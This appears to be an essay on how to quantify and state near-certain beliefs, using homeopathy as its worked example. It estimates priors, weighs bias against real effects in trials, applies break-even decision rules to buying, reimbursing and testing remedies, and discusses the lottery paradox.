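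Atwood's complaint is about statistical significance. A trial of prayer for seriously ill heart patients reported a benefit with a P value of 0.04, which means that if prayer did nothing, a difference at least as large would appear by chance in 4% of such trials. Atwood calculated in another Science-Based Medicine post that such a result multiplies the odds of a real effect by about seven at most, so someone who began at even odds should still think there is about a 12% chance that prayer has no effect. Many doctors would instead read the P value as a 96% probability that prayer works.

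He invited readers to try the same calculation on homeopathy, with prior odds from 8 to 1 against it to 99,999 to 1 against it, and said that even this range was far too favorable to homeopathy. A factor of seven changes odds of 8 to 1 against to about even, and odds of 99,999 to 1 against to about 14,000 to 1 against. A stricter threshold doesn't change this much. *Science-based medicine conference, part 4* (Lippard, 2009) summarizes a talk in which Atwood used a factor of 15 for a P value of 0.01, which raises a prior of 1% to 13%.

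The neurologist Steven Novella wrote a 2014 paper with Gorski on testing implausible treatments. In his summary of it, the NESS's *Researching Magic* (2014), he adds that positive trials of such treatments are mostly false positives. Suppose that one in 100,000 such treatments works, and that a useless treatment has a 5% chance of a positive trial. If researchers tested 100,000 of them, they would get about 5,000 false positives and at most one true positive.

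Lex Rutten, a Dutch homeopathic doctor, and other homeopathy researchers call this attitude "plausibility bias". *Homeopathy in upper respiratory tract infections* (Rutten, Lewith and colleagues, 2010) applies the idea to colds and similar illnesses. Peter Fisher, one of these researchers, pointed out that many doctors prescribe antibiotics for these infections because they understand how antibiotics work, although most of the infections are viral and trials show little benefit. The same doctors dismiss trials that favor homeopathy because they can't see how it could work.

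This is a fair criticism of the doctors. Gorski, writing under the pen name Orac in Respectful Insolence's *Homeopathy and “plausibility bias” versus science*, agreed that they overprescribe antibiotics, but said that the solution was to stop doing so, not to be equally lenient with homeopathy. A better objection to the comparison is that the lack of any possible mechanism is strong evidence against a treatment, while a plausible mechanism is only weak evidence that a drug works, because most drugs with one still fail. Atwood quotes an industry estimate that only one in 5,000 compounds that enter preclinical testing may reach pharmacies. Someone can therefore consistently give little weight to the theory behind antibiotics for colds and a lot of weight to the chemistry of a 30C remedy.

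Rutten and his colleagues also borrowed an analogy from the philosopher Susan Haack, who compared evidence to a crossword, in which each answer has to fit both its clue and the answers that cross it. They treated "does it work?" as the main entry and "how could it work?" as a crossing one, and argued that disbelief about the second was distorting judgments of the first. Gorski replied that the crossing entries are most of physics and chemistry, and that an occasional positive trial doesn't fit with them. His argument is stronger, since a doubtful answer in a crossword should give way to a dozen secure ones. Novella similarly says in The NESS's *Ernst on Homeopathy* (2014) that plausibility is itself a matter of evidence, because it summarizes what other research has found.

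Rutten and his colleagues, who research homeopathy, were partly right to complain of "sweeping statements" about scientific impossibility, since a credence of zero or 10⁻⁶⁰ would be one. Critics also often say that homeopathy's plausibility "approaches zero" without saying how close. Atwood lists earlier clinical trials among the things that should determine a prior, which is reasonable for judging the next trial. But a person who lowers her prior because the old trials were poor would count the same evidence twice if she used those trials to lower it again. The estimate of one in 100,000 above avoids this because it uses no clinical trials.

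In *How can we change beliefs* (2008), Rutten argues that trials can't settle the dispute because the two sides start from different paradigms rather than a shared prior. He adds that a trial can refute the placebo explanation but can't reveal the mechanism, so it can't overturn existing beliefs. *Bayes, bias and plausibility* (2008), an editorial in the same issue of *Homeopathy*, mentions his comparison with the O. J. Simpson murder trial, where the jurors' attitudes to the police were decisive.

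The comparison is a good one, though it helps explain the stalemate in a different way than Rutten does. A juror who suspects the police of planting evidence won't change her mind when the same police produce more evidence. Similarly, after many positive trials, someone who began with W at 0.5 and B at 0.1 will be about 83% sure that homeopathy works, while a skeptic who began with W at one in a million will have reached only one in 100,000. Atwood argued in a later Science-Based Medicine post that a series of successful trials must eventually bring skeptics and enthusiasts together, but he noted that this assumes everyone agrees that the data are credible. That assumption fails for anyone who takes B seriously.

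So the obstacle is bias, whereas Rutten thought it was the missing mechanism. A trial result that W made likely and B made very unlikely would shift the skeptic's degree of belief even if nobody could explain it.

### Results that would separate W from B

B predicts only some kinds of positive trials. Bias shouldn't produce large benefits that persist in bigger, registered trials with careful concealment, or cures of diseases that nobody recovers from untreated. A drug that worked well would easily produce such results. For instance, before antibiotics were used to treat peptic ulcers, the ulcers came back in 50% to 90% of patients after healing. Killing the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* cut this to about 10%, and several independent trials found the same thing.

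Small real effects are harder to tell from bias than large ones. The best test would be a large trial that homeopaths and skeptics design and run together. An outsider would hold the code for which patients got the remedy, and the researchers would commit to publishing whatever the result. Suppose that such a trial has an even chance of a clearly positive result if W is true, since the researchers might choose the wrong remedy, and one chance in 200 if W is false, from luck, undetected cheating and broken concealment combined. A success would then multiply the odds for W by 100, which is 20 decibels. If the odds start at −50 decibels, two successes would raise them to −10, or a probability of about 9%, and a third would raise them to +10, or about 91%. The three trials would need to involve different people, because a shared flaw could explain all three results.

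A failure would matter much less. It would happen half the time if W is true and nearly always if W is false, so it would only halve the odds for W. That is why hundreds of disappointing trials do less to refute homeopathy than one might expect. W is very vague, and its defenders can always say that another remedy or another illness would have shown the effect.

Fisher and his colleagues proposed a large "pragmatic" trial in ordinary clinics to see whether homeopathy reduces the use of antibiotics. Gorski objected that such trials usually don't conceal which patients get homeopathy. Patients who know they are getting it may use fewer antibiotics just because they feel well looked after, so a good result would be likely whether or not W is true. The trial might help a health service decide whether to employ homeopaths, but it wouldn't show whether the pills do anything.

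Both sides might agree on laboratory experiments instead. Fisher's group called a clinical trial "a clumsy and expensive way" of finding out whether very high dilutions affect the body, and preferred experiments on cells or animals. These can be cheap to repeat. If a 30C preparation reliably changed the behavior of cells, a skeptic could code the tubes herself and see the change, much as Jaynes's critics could run his programs on their own data.

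So far that hasn't happened. Rutten and his colleagues cited a 2007 review of 67 laboratory experiments, in which nearly three quarters of the replicated studies reported effects from high dilutions. But the review found that no positive result was stable enough for all investigators to reproduce. That pattern is quite likely under B and somewhat less likely under W, though W doesn't rule it out, since some real biological effects are fragile.

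### A range for the final answer

The chemistry puts W somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in a million before any trials. The trials then pull in both directions. The positive ones raise W by a factor of two at most if B starts at 0.5 or more, as it should. The shrinking effects in better trials, the effect that vanished when *Nature*'s observers had the tubes coded, and the lack of a reproducible laboratory result all fit B better than W. Together they might reduce W by a factor of two to five, but no more, because a small or fragile effect could have left much the same record. These adjustments are smaller than the uncertainty about the chemistry, so the range hardly changes:

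| | Credence that homeopathy doesn't work | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99.99% | about 10,000 to 1 | 40 decibels |
| Middle | 99.999% | about 100,000 to 1 | 50 decibels |
| Confident | 99.9999% | about a million to 1 | 60 decibels |

The overconfidence found in the 1977 experiments is a reason to be careful with odds this high, though the figures here come from separate estimates, each open to dispute. A reader who thinks no one should claim more than 99.9% has to find a reason for ten times more doubt, for example by giving the theory of water one chance in ten of being wrong about this. A reader who wants to claim 99.9999999% has to explain why the argument from chemistry could hardly be wrong.

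The range applies to the claim about *all* remedies at 12C or beyond and *all* illnesses. A narrower claim, such as that 30C caffeine doesn't cure insomnia, deserves more confidence, because even if W is true, the remedy that works is probably a different one. But the claim that nothing sold as homeopathic has a specific effect deserves much less confidence, because manufacturers dilute some products only slightly.

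## How near-certain beliefs can be stated and acted on

The woman who said "approximately 100%" could now give a figure. On the estimates above, she should be between 99.99% and 99.9999% sure that highly diluted remedies have no specific effect. But few people talk in figures like these. If her friend asked what "approximately" meant, she could give any of five answers:

- My confidence rounds to 100%.
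- I have some doubt, but it is too small for me to estimate.
- The doubt is too small to affect what we are deciding.
- I am certain in the ordinary sense of the word.
- I don't expect any evidence to change my mind.

All five may be true of her, but they commit her to different things.

### What each answer commits her to

If someone rounds their confidence to the nearest whole percent, "100%" means anything above 99.5%, which allows up to one chance in 200 of being wrong. Someone who is 99.6% sure and someone who is 99.9999% sure would both say "100%", though the first has 4,000 times as much doubt as the second. Rounding does no harm in conversation, but it misleads a listener who wants to multiply the doubt by a large sum of money or number of lives.

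Someone whose doubt is too small to estimate can usually still give an upper limit, such as one in 10,000. Even very unlikely events can deserve different numbers. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander points out that people are very unlikely to reach Pluto by 2050 and also very unlikely to reach the Andromeda galaxy. But reaching Andromeda would mean overturning physical law, so it deserves a lower probability. Calling a doubt "too small to estimate" is misleading if the speaker or her listener then treats it as zero. It is also misleading if she can't estimate the doubt because she has never thought about the subject, since that is no reason to think the doubt is small.

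Someone who says her doubt is "too small to affect what we are deciding" tells us much less about her confidence than she seems to. Beddor imagines a woman called Mindy who thinks there is a 1% chance of snow tomorrow and is offered a bet that pays $1 million if it snows and costs her a penny if it doesn't. She should take it, and she would also take it if she were certain of snow, so her doubt about snow makes no difference to her decision, although she is 99% sure that it won't snow. The answer is therefore about one choice and misleads anyone who applies it to another.

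On a contextualist view, a person needs only to have ruled out the possibilities that matter in the conversation to be "certain" in the ordinary sense. A commenter under *Absolute Authority* wanted to reclaim the word for this use. He said that we are certain that life evolved because the doubt is small enough to forget, and that nothing would count as certain on any stricter meaning.

A person who is certain in this sense takes the claim for granted. Beddor contrasts reasoning from "the store is open" with reasoning from "it's 99.99% likely that the store is open". Only the second gives a person any reason to phone ahead. The woman therefore misleads people if she says "certain" while quietly hedging or ignoring a possibility they take seriously.

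Someone who says "I don't expect any evidence to change my mind" can mean that such evidence is unlikely to turn up. If she is nearly certain and follows conditionalization, this already follows from her credence, because her credence today must equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose she gives homeopathy one chance in 100,000 of working. If there were a chance r that she would later reach even odds, the average would be at least r/2, so r can't be more than one in 50,000. The statement can also be true when she isn't confident. She may be 50% sure that a coin tossed last year, which nobody looked at, landed heads, and nothing will ever change that.

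She may instead mean that no evidence she can foresee would change her mind if it turned up, which is separate from how confident she is. Suppose she gives a one-in-a-million chance both to 429783 having won last night's lottery and to homeopathy working. Then a newspaper prints 429783 as the winning number. If newspapers misprint the result once in 1,000 times, and a misprint is equally likely to be any number, the chance of seeing 429783 by mistake is about one in a billion. The report is therefore 90 decibels of evidence, which raises her confidence from −60 to +30 decibels, or 99.9%.

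A newspaper report that homeopathy works would barely change the view of someone nearly certain that it doesn't, because newspapers often print such reports about treatments that don't work. Commenters on Chris Hallquist's essay about the number 53, *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain*, made this point in response to the Christian apologist William Lane Craig, who had used lottery results to argue that extraordinary claims don't need extraordinary evidence.

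Alexander similarly gives a 0.001% chance that vaccines cause autism and suggests the same figure for drinking monkey blood. He has dozens of excellent studies on vaccines and none on monkey blood. A probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it, so a listener has to ask.

### When a doubt should change a decision

Whether a small doubt matters depends on what the person could gain by acting on it. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, B the benefit of acting on the doubt if the claim *is* false, and c the cost of acting on it. She should act on the doubt only if

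p × B > c

Equivalently, p must be greater than c/B, the break-even probability. The table applies the rule to four decisions about homeopathy. All the figures except the 40 million euros are illustrative.

| Acting on the doubt means | Cost | Benefit if homeopathy works | Worth it if the chance that it works is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a remedy for a cold | $10 | $100 | 1 in 10 |
| Paying for remedies through public insurance for a year | 40 million euros | 2 billion euros | 1 in 50 |
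| Funding up to three trials | about $1 million | $1.25 billion | 1 in 1,250 |
| Giving up a proven cancer treatment | 30 points of survival | 50 points of survival | 3 in 5 |

Her doubt, at about one in 100,000, is below all four thresholds, though by very different margins. The cold remedy is an easy case because getting over a cold would have to be worth $1 million to her for a $10 bottle to be worth buying for its specific effect. She might still buy it because the ritual comforts her, but that reason doesn't depend on the probability that homeopathy works.

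A dying patient with no other treatment left is a harder case. If he values a cure at $10 million, a $10 bottle breaks even at a one in a million chance of curing him, and the woman's doubt is larger than that. But her one in 100,000 is the chance that *some* remedy helps with *some* illness. If that were true, a generous guess is that one bottle in a thousand would cure his disease. His chance is then one in 100 million, and the bottle is worth ten cents to him. He probably also has better long shots, such as a trial of a new drug.

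A cancer patient who has a proven treatment doesn't need to be confident that homeopathy fails in order to decide against switching to it. Suppose that 80% of patients survive with the treatment and 50% without it, and that homeopathy, if it works, cures everyone. A patient who switches has a survival chance of 50% plus half the probability that homeopathy works, which exceeds 80% only if that probability is above 60%. Someone who thinks homeopathy has a 50% chance of curing cancer should therefore still keep the treatment, though she can take the pills as well.

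### Paying for remedies and paying for trials

In March 2026, a commission on the finances of Germany's statutory health insurance recommended that insurers stop covering homeopathy, which would save about 40 million euros from 2027, according to the pharmacy news site Apotheke Adhoc's *Keine Erstattung von Homöopathie mehr* ("No more reimbursement of homeopathy"). From 1 January 2027, insurers may no longer offer it as a voluntary benefit. One insurer, Securvita, will instead let members put points from its bonus program toward homeopathic treatment, according to Apotheke Adhoc's *Securvita*.

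If the yearly cost is 40 million euros and there is one chance in 100,000 that the remedies have specific effects, those effects would have to be worth 4 trillion euros a year to justify the cost. That is roughly Germany's annual GDP.

Nearly 100 people, including well-known politicians, signed an open letter calling the change an expensive mistake at patients' expense (Apotheke Adhoc's *Bekannte Politiker unterstützen Homöopathie als Kassenleistung*). They could be right about the expense even if the pills are inert, for example if patients who lost their long talks with a homeopath turned to more expensive care. To find out, researchers would have to study what patients do, because greater certainty about the pills wouldn't answer that question.

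British ministers gave a reason of this kind in the *Government Response to the Science and Technology Committee report 'Evidence Check 2'* (2010), saying that the National Health Service (NHS) offered homeopathy mainly to give patients a choice. But the Government's Chief Scientific Adviser worried that people would assume that anything the NHS offers works. Paying for a remedy affects what the public believes about it, whatever the reason for paying, so the harms of paying include the mistakes that patients make as a result.

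The decision about trials is the closest of the four. The figures assume that researchers stop after the first failure, and that three successes in a row would convince nearly everyone. Since homeopathy almost certainly doesn't work, they will nearly always stop after one trial, at a cost of $1 million. If it does work, each trial has an even chance of success, so the chance of three successes is one in eight, and a discovery worth $10 billion gives an expected benefit of $1.25 billion. Multiplying this by the one in 100,000 chance that homeopathy works gives $12,500, far less than the cost.

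A defender of homeopathy could fairly say that $10 billion is too low a value for the discovery that homeopathy works, because it would transform physics as well as medicine. If the discovery were worth $800 billion, the trials would break even. But other researchers want the same money. If a $1 million trial of an ordinary drug has one chance in ten of producing a benefit worth $100 million, it is worth $10 million on average. For a homeopathy trial to match that, the discovery would have to be worth $8 trillion.

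A coded laboratory experiment with the same one in eight chance of revealing a real effect, but costing $10,000, would just be worth doing, even if the discovery were valued at only $10 billion.

### Why "99%" is a bad way to say "basically 100%"

Hallquist noticed that many people, when they learn that they can't be 100% certain of anything, start saying 99% or 99.9% where they used to say 100%. This can be a bigger mistake than the one they are correcting. Someone who is only 99% sure that homeopathy doesn't work gives it one chance in 100 of working. That is above the one-in-1,250 threshold for funding trials, so she should fund them. If she is really 99.999% sure, saying 99% overstates her doubt by a factor of a thousand.

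Hallquist's example was a 0.1% chance of death. Someone who takes that risk every day has a 0.999ⁿ chance of surviving n days, which falls to one half after about 693 days, or a little under two years, and to one third after three years. So nobody should make a habit of something with a 0.1% chance of killing them. But a person who wrongly thinks that going outdoors carries this risk may never leave the house. At a risk of one in a million a day, the chance of survival would take about 1,900 years to fall to one half.

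He suggested sorting improbable claims into at least three classes. Some have a probability of around 1%, and you shouldn't bet your life on them if you can help it. Others are around one in a million, like many ordinary ways to die. He put the risk of dying on a 100-mile car journey at roughly this level. The rest, such as demons overrunning the Earth, are so improbable that they would matter only in a world where the evidence was radically different.

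The classes are rough, but they are a good check on a numerical probability. The claim that some highly diluted remedy works belongs near the car journey, or a little above it. The claim that a particular 30C remedy cures a particular cancer belongs much closer to the demons. Hallquist thought that people were too reluctant to use the last class. He also thought that someone who says "99%" for "basically 100%" will have trouble with a sentence like "I'm 99% sure this won't happen, but the stakes are high enough to prepare for it", where the remaining 1% is the reason to prepare.

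### How small doubts add up

A doubt that is negligible for one belief may matter for a large collection of them. As in the calibration example, a person who holds 10,000 independent beliefs at 99.99% each has only about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of being right about all of them. She should be sure of each belief while also thinking that at least one is probably false.

The 37% depends on the beliefs being independent. Other relationships between them give very different answers:

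| 10,000 claims, each with a probability of 99.99% | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|
| "This ticket will lose", said of each ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with one winner | 0% |
| Independent claims | 37% |
| Claims that are all true or all false together | 99.99% |

The claim that *no* highly diluted remedy works covers thousands of remedies. If a thousand of them each had an independent chance of one in 100,000 of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 1%. But the main reason for doubt is the same for all of them, since they could work only if chemists were wrong about water. So the chance that at least one works can stay near one in 100,000.

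The lottery in the table creates a problem for the popular view that believing something means having a credence in it above some threshold. If the threshold is 99.9%, a person believes of each ticket that it will lose. If she may combine these beliefs, she also believes that every ticket will lose. But she knows that one will win, so her beliefs contradict each other. This is the *lottery paradox*, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961. Any threshold below 100% has the same problem in a large enough lottery.

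Kyburg's solution was to give up the rule that a person who believes two claims should also believe that both are true. Without that rule, she can no longer reason freely from many beliefs at once. If she is 99.99% sure of each of 100 independent premises, she is only 99% sure that all of them are true, which is below the threshold. Others keep the rule and say that nobody should believe outright that a ticket will lose, only that it is very likely to. This fits how people talk about lotteries, but it requires abandoning the threshold view, since a credence of 99.99% is no longer enough to believe that a ticket will lose, though it apparently is enough to believe a claim about geography.

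Kyburg's solution seems better for someone who says she is approximately 100% certain, because she has admitted some doubt, and doubts add up across many claims. The philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every sentence in his book but writes in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. His probabilities are coherent, although he sounds inconsistent. The woman can likewise believe each of her 10,000 claims and expect one to be wrong. She would be inconsistent only if she gave each claim probability one, because she would then have to give probability one to all of them being true.

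### When to treat a question as settled

The neurologist Steven Novella has argued on Science-Based Medicine that homeopathy is a settled question, although he thinks there is no absolute proof in science. He says scientists should assume that a new treatment does nothing until the evidence is good enough to reject that assumption. To judge whether it is, he asks whether the existing data could have arisen if the treatment didn't work. He thinks the data from more than a century of research on homeopathy clearly could have.

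He concludes from this that it is unethical to treat patients with homeopathy, and wasteful and probably unethical to run more clinical trials of it. In his view, insurers shouldn't cover it, American regulators shouldn't approve it, and medical professions shouldn't teach it. Anyone who wants to reopen the question has to find a reason in basic science to take the idea seriously.

Trials of homeopathy and of antibiotics for colds have both disappointed. In Science-Based Medicine's *Homeopathy and plausibility*, Novella would continue research only where success is plausible. He would still allow research on antibiotics for colds, because a few patients also have bacterial infections and researchers might learn to identify them.

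Novella also says the data confirm that homeopathy doesn't work, but his question can't show that, because the trial results would also be consistent with a small effect. His confidence has to come mostly from chemistry, and he would probably agree.

One objection is that declaring a question settled stops people from finding out that they were wrong. If trials are unethical because there is no good evidence for a treatment, and new evidence can come only from trials, the verdict can't be overturned. Novella answers this by still allowing basic research. That is reasonable for claims about what water can do, which a laboratory can test. It is less satisfactory when homeopaths say that the effect appears only in sick people who take the right remedy, because a clinical trial may be the only way to test that claim.

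In 2010, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that further clinical trials of homeopathy could not be justified, as UK Parliament's *MPs urge Government to withdraw NHS funding of homeopathy* (2010) reports. The committee also said that entering patients into trials to answer a settled question was unethical. The UK Government agreed that more trials seemed to offer little advantage, but replied that research "cannot be categorically ruled out" because its funding bodies don't exclude any subject in advance. The Chief Scientific Adviser couldn't imagine a credible research proposal but accepted that one was logically possible.

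This follows from the decision rule, although it may look like civil servants avoiding a decision. Reading an application takes a few hours, whereas a trial may cost $1 million, so a doubt of one in 100,000 can justify the reading without justifying the trial. The ethical objection depends on what patients give up. It is strong if they would miss a treatment that works, and weak if they have a cold and know they may get a placebo.

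A question is settled for a particular purpose when the remaining doubt is too small to be worth acting on. For example, funders can reasonably treat the question of whether homeopathy works as settled and refuse to pay for trials, provided they say which obtainable results would make them reconsider.

### Wording that keeps the claim firm and the doubt visible

Skeptics often state their view in a way that conveys only their confidence or only their doubt. In their meta-analysis comparing homeopathy with conventional medicine, Shang and colleagues acknowledged that "to prove a negative is impossible" and concluded that their results were compatible with the hypothesis that homeopathy's effects are placebo effects. Both statements are fair, but the results were also compatible with a small effect, so a reader can't tell how confident to be. David Gorski discussed their work in *Homeopaths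 swing and miss yet again* (Respectful Insolence, 2012) and wrote that homeopathy can't work unless large parts of physics and chemistry are seriously wrong. His wording is better because it makes a firm claim and identifies what would have to be mistaken for the claim to be false.

In Science-Based Medicine's *Plausibility bias*, Gorski puts the chances that homeopathy can work at zero "for all practical intents and purposes". It would help to say which purposes, because the chances can be treated as zero when deciding whether to buy the pills, but less clearly when deciding whether to run a $10,000 experiment.

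People often say "there is no evidence that homeopathy works", and the German commission wrote something close to it. Astral Codex Ten's *The phrase no evidence is a red flag* points out that the same words are used for things that nobody has tested, things that are obviously true and things that are almost certainly false. In one sense there was no evidence that parachutes prevent injuries, since a paper in a medical journal pointed out that nobody had done a study proving it. According to a blog post at the BMJ, practitioners of alternative medicine also regularly silence critics by answering that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. Someone who thinks that homeopathy doesn't work should say so, and give the chemistry as the reason.

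A figure on its own can also fail. Yudkowsky warned in *Absolute Authority* that people who are used to authorities claiming certainty will hear "science is probabilistic" as a confession and ignore whatever comes next. So it is best to put the claim first, without qualification, and to attach the doubt to a number and a reason. For example, the woman could say:

"Highly diluted homeopathic remedies work no better than placebo. There is perhaps one chance in 100,000 that I'm wrong, mainly because chemists might have missed something about water. I'd change my mind if a laboratory effect kept appearing after skeptics had coded the tubes so that the experimenters couldn't tell which ones held the remedy."

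That is too long for most conversations, so over dinner she can say that homeopathy doesn't work. If her friend asks whether she is 100% sure, she can say, "No, about 99.999%."
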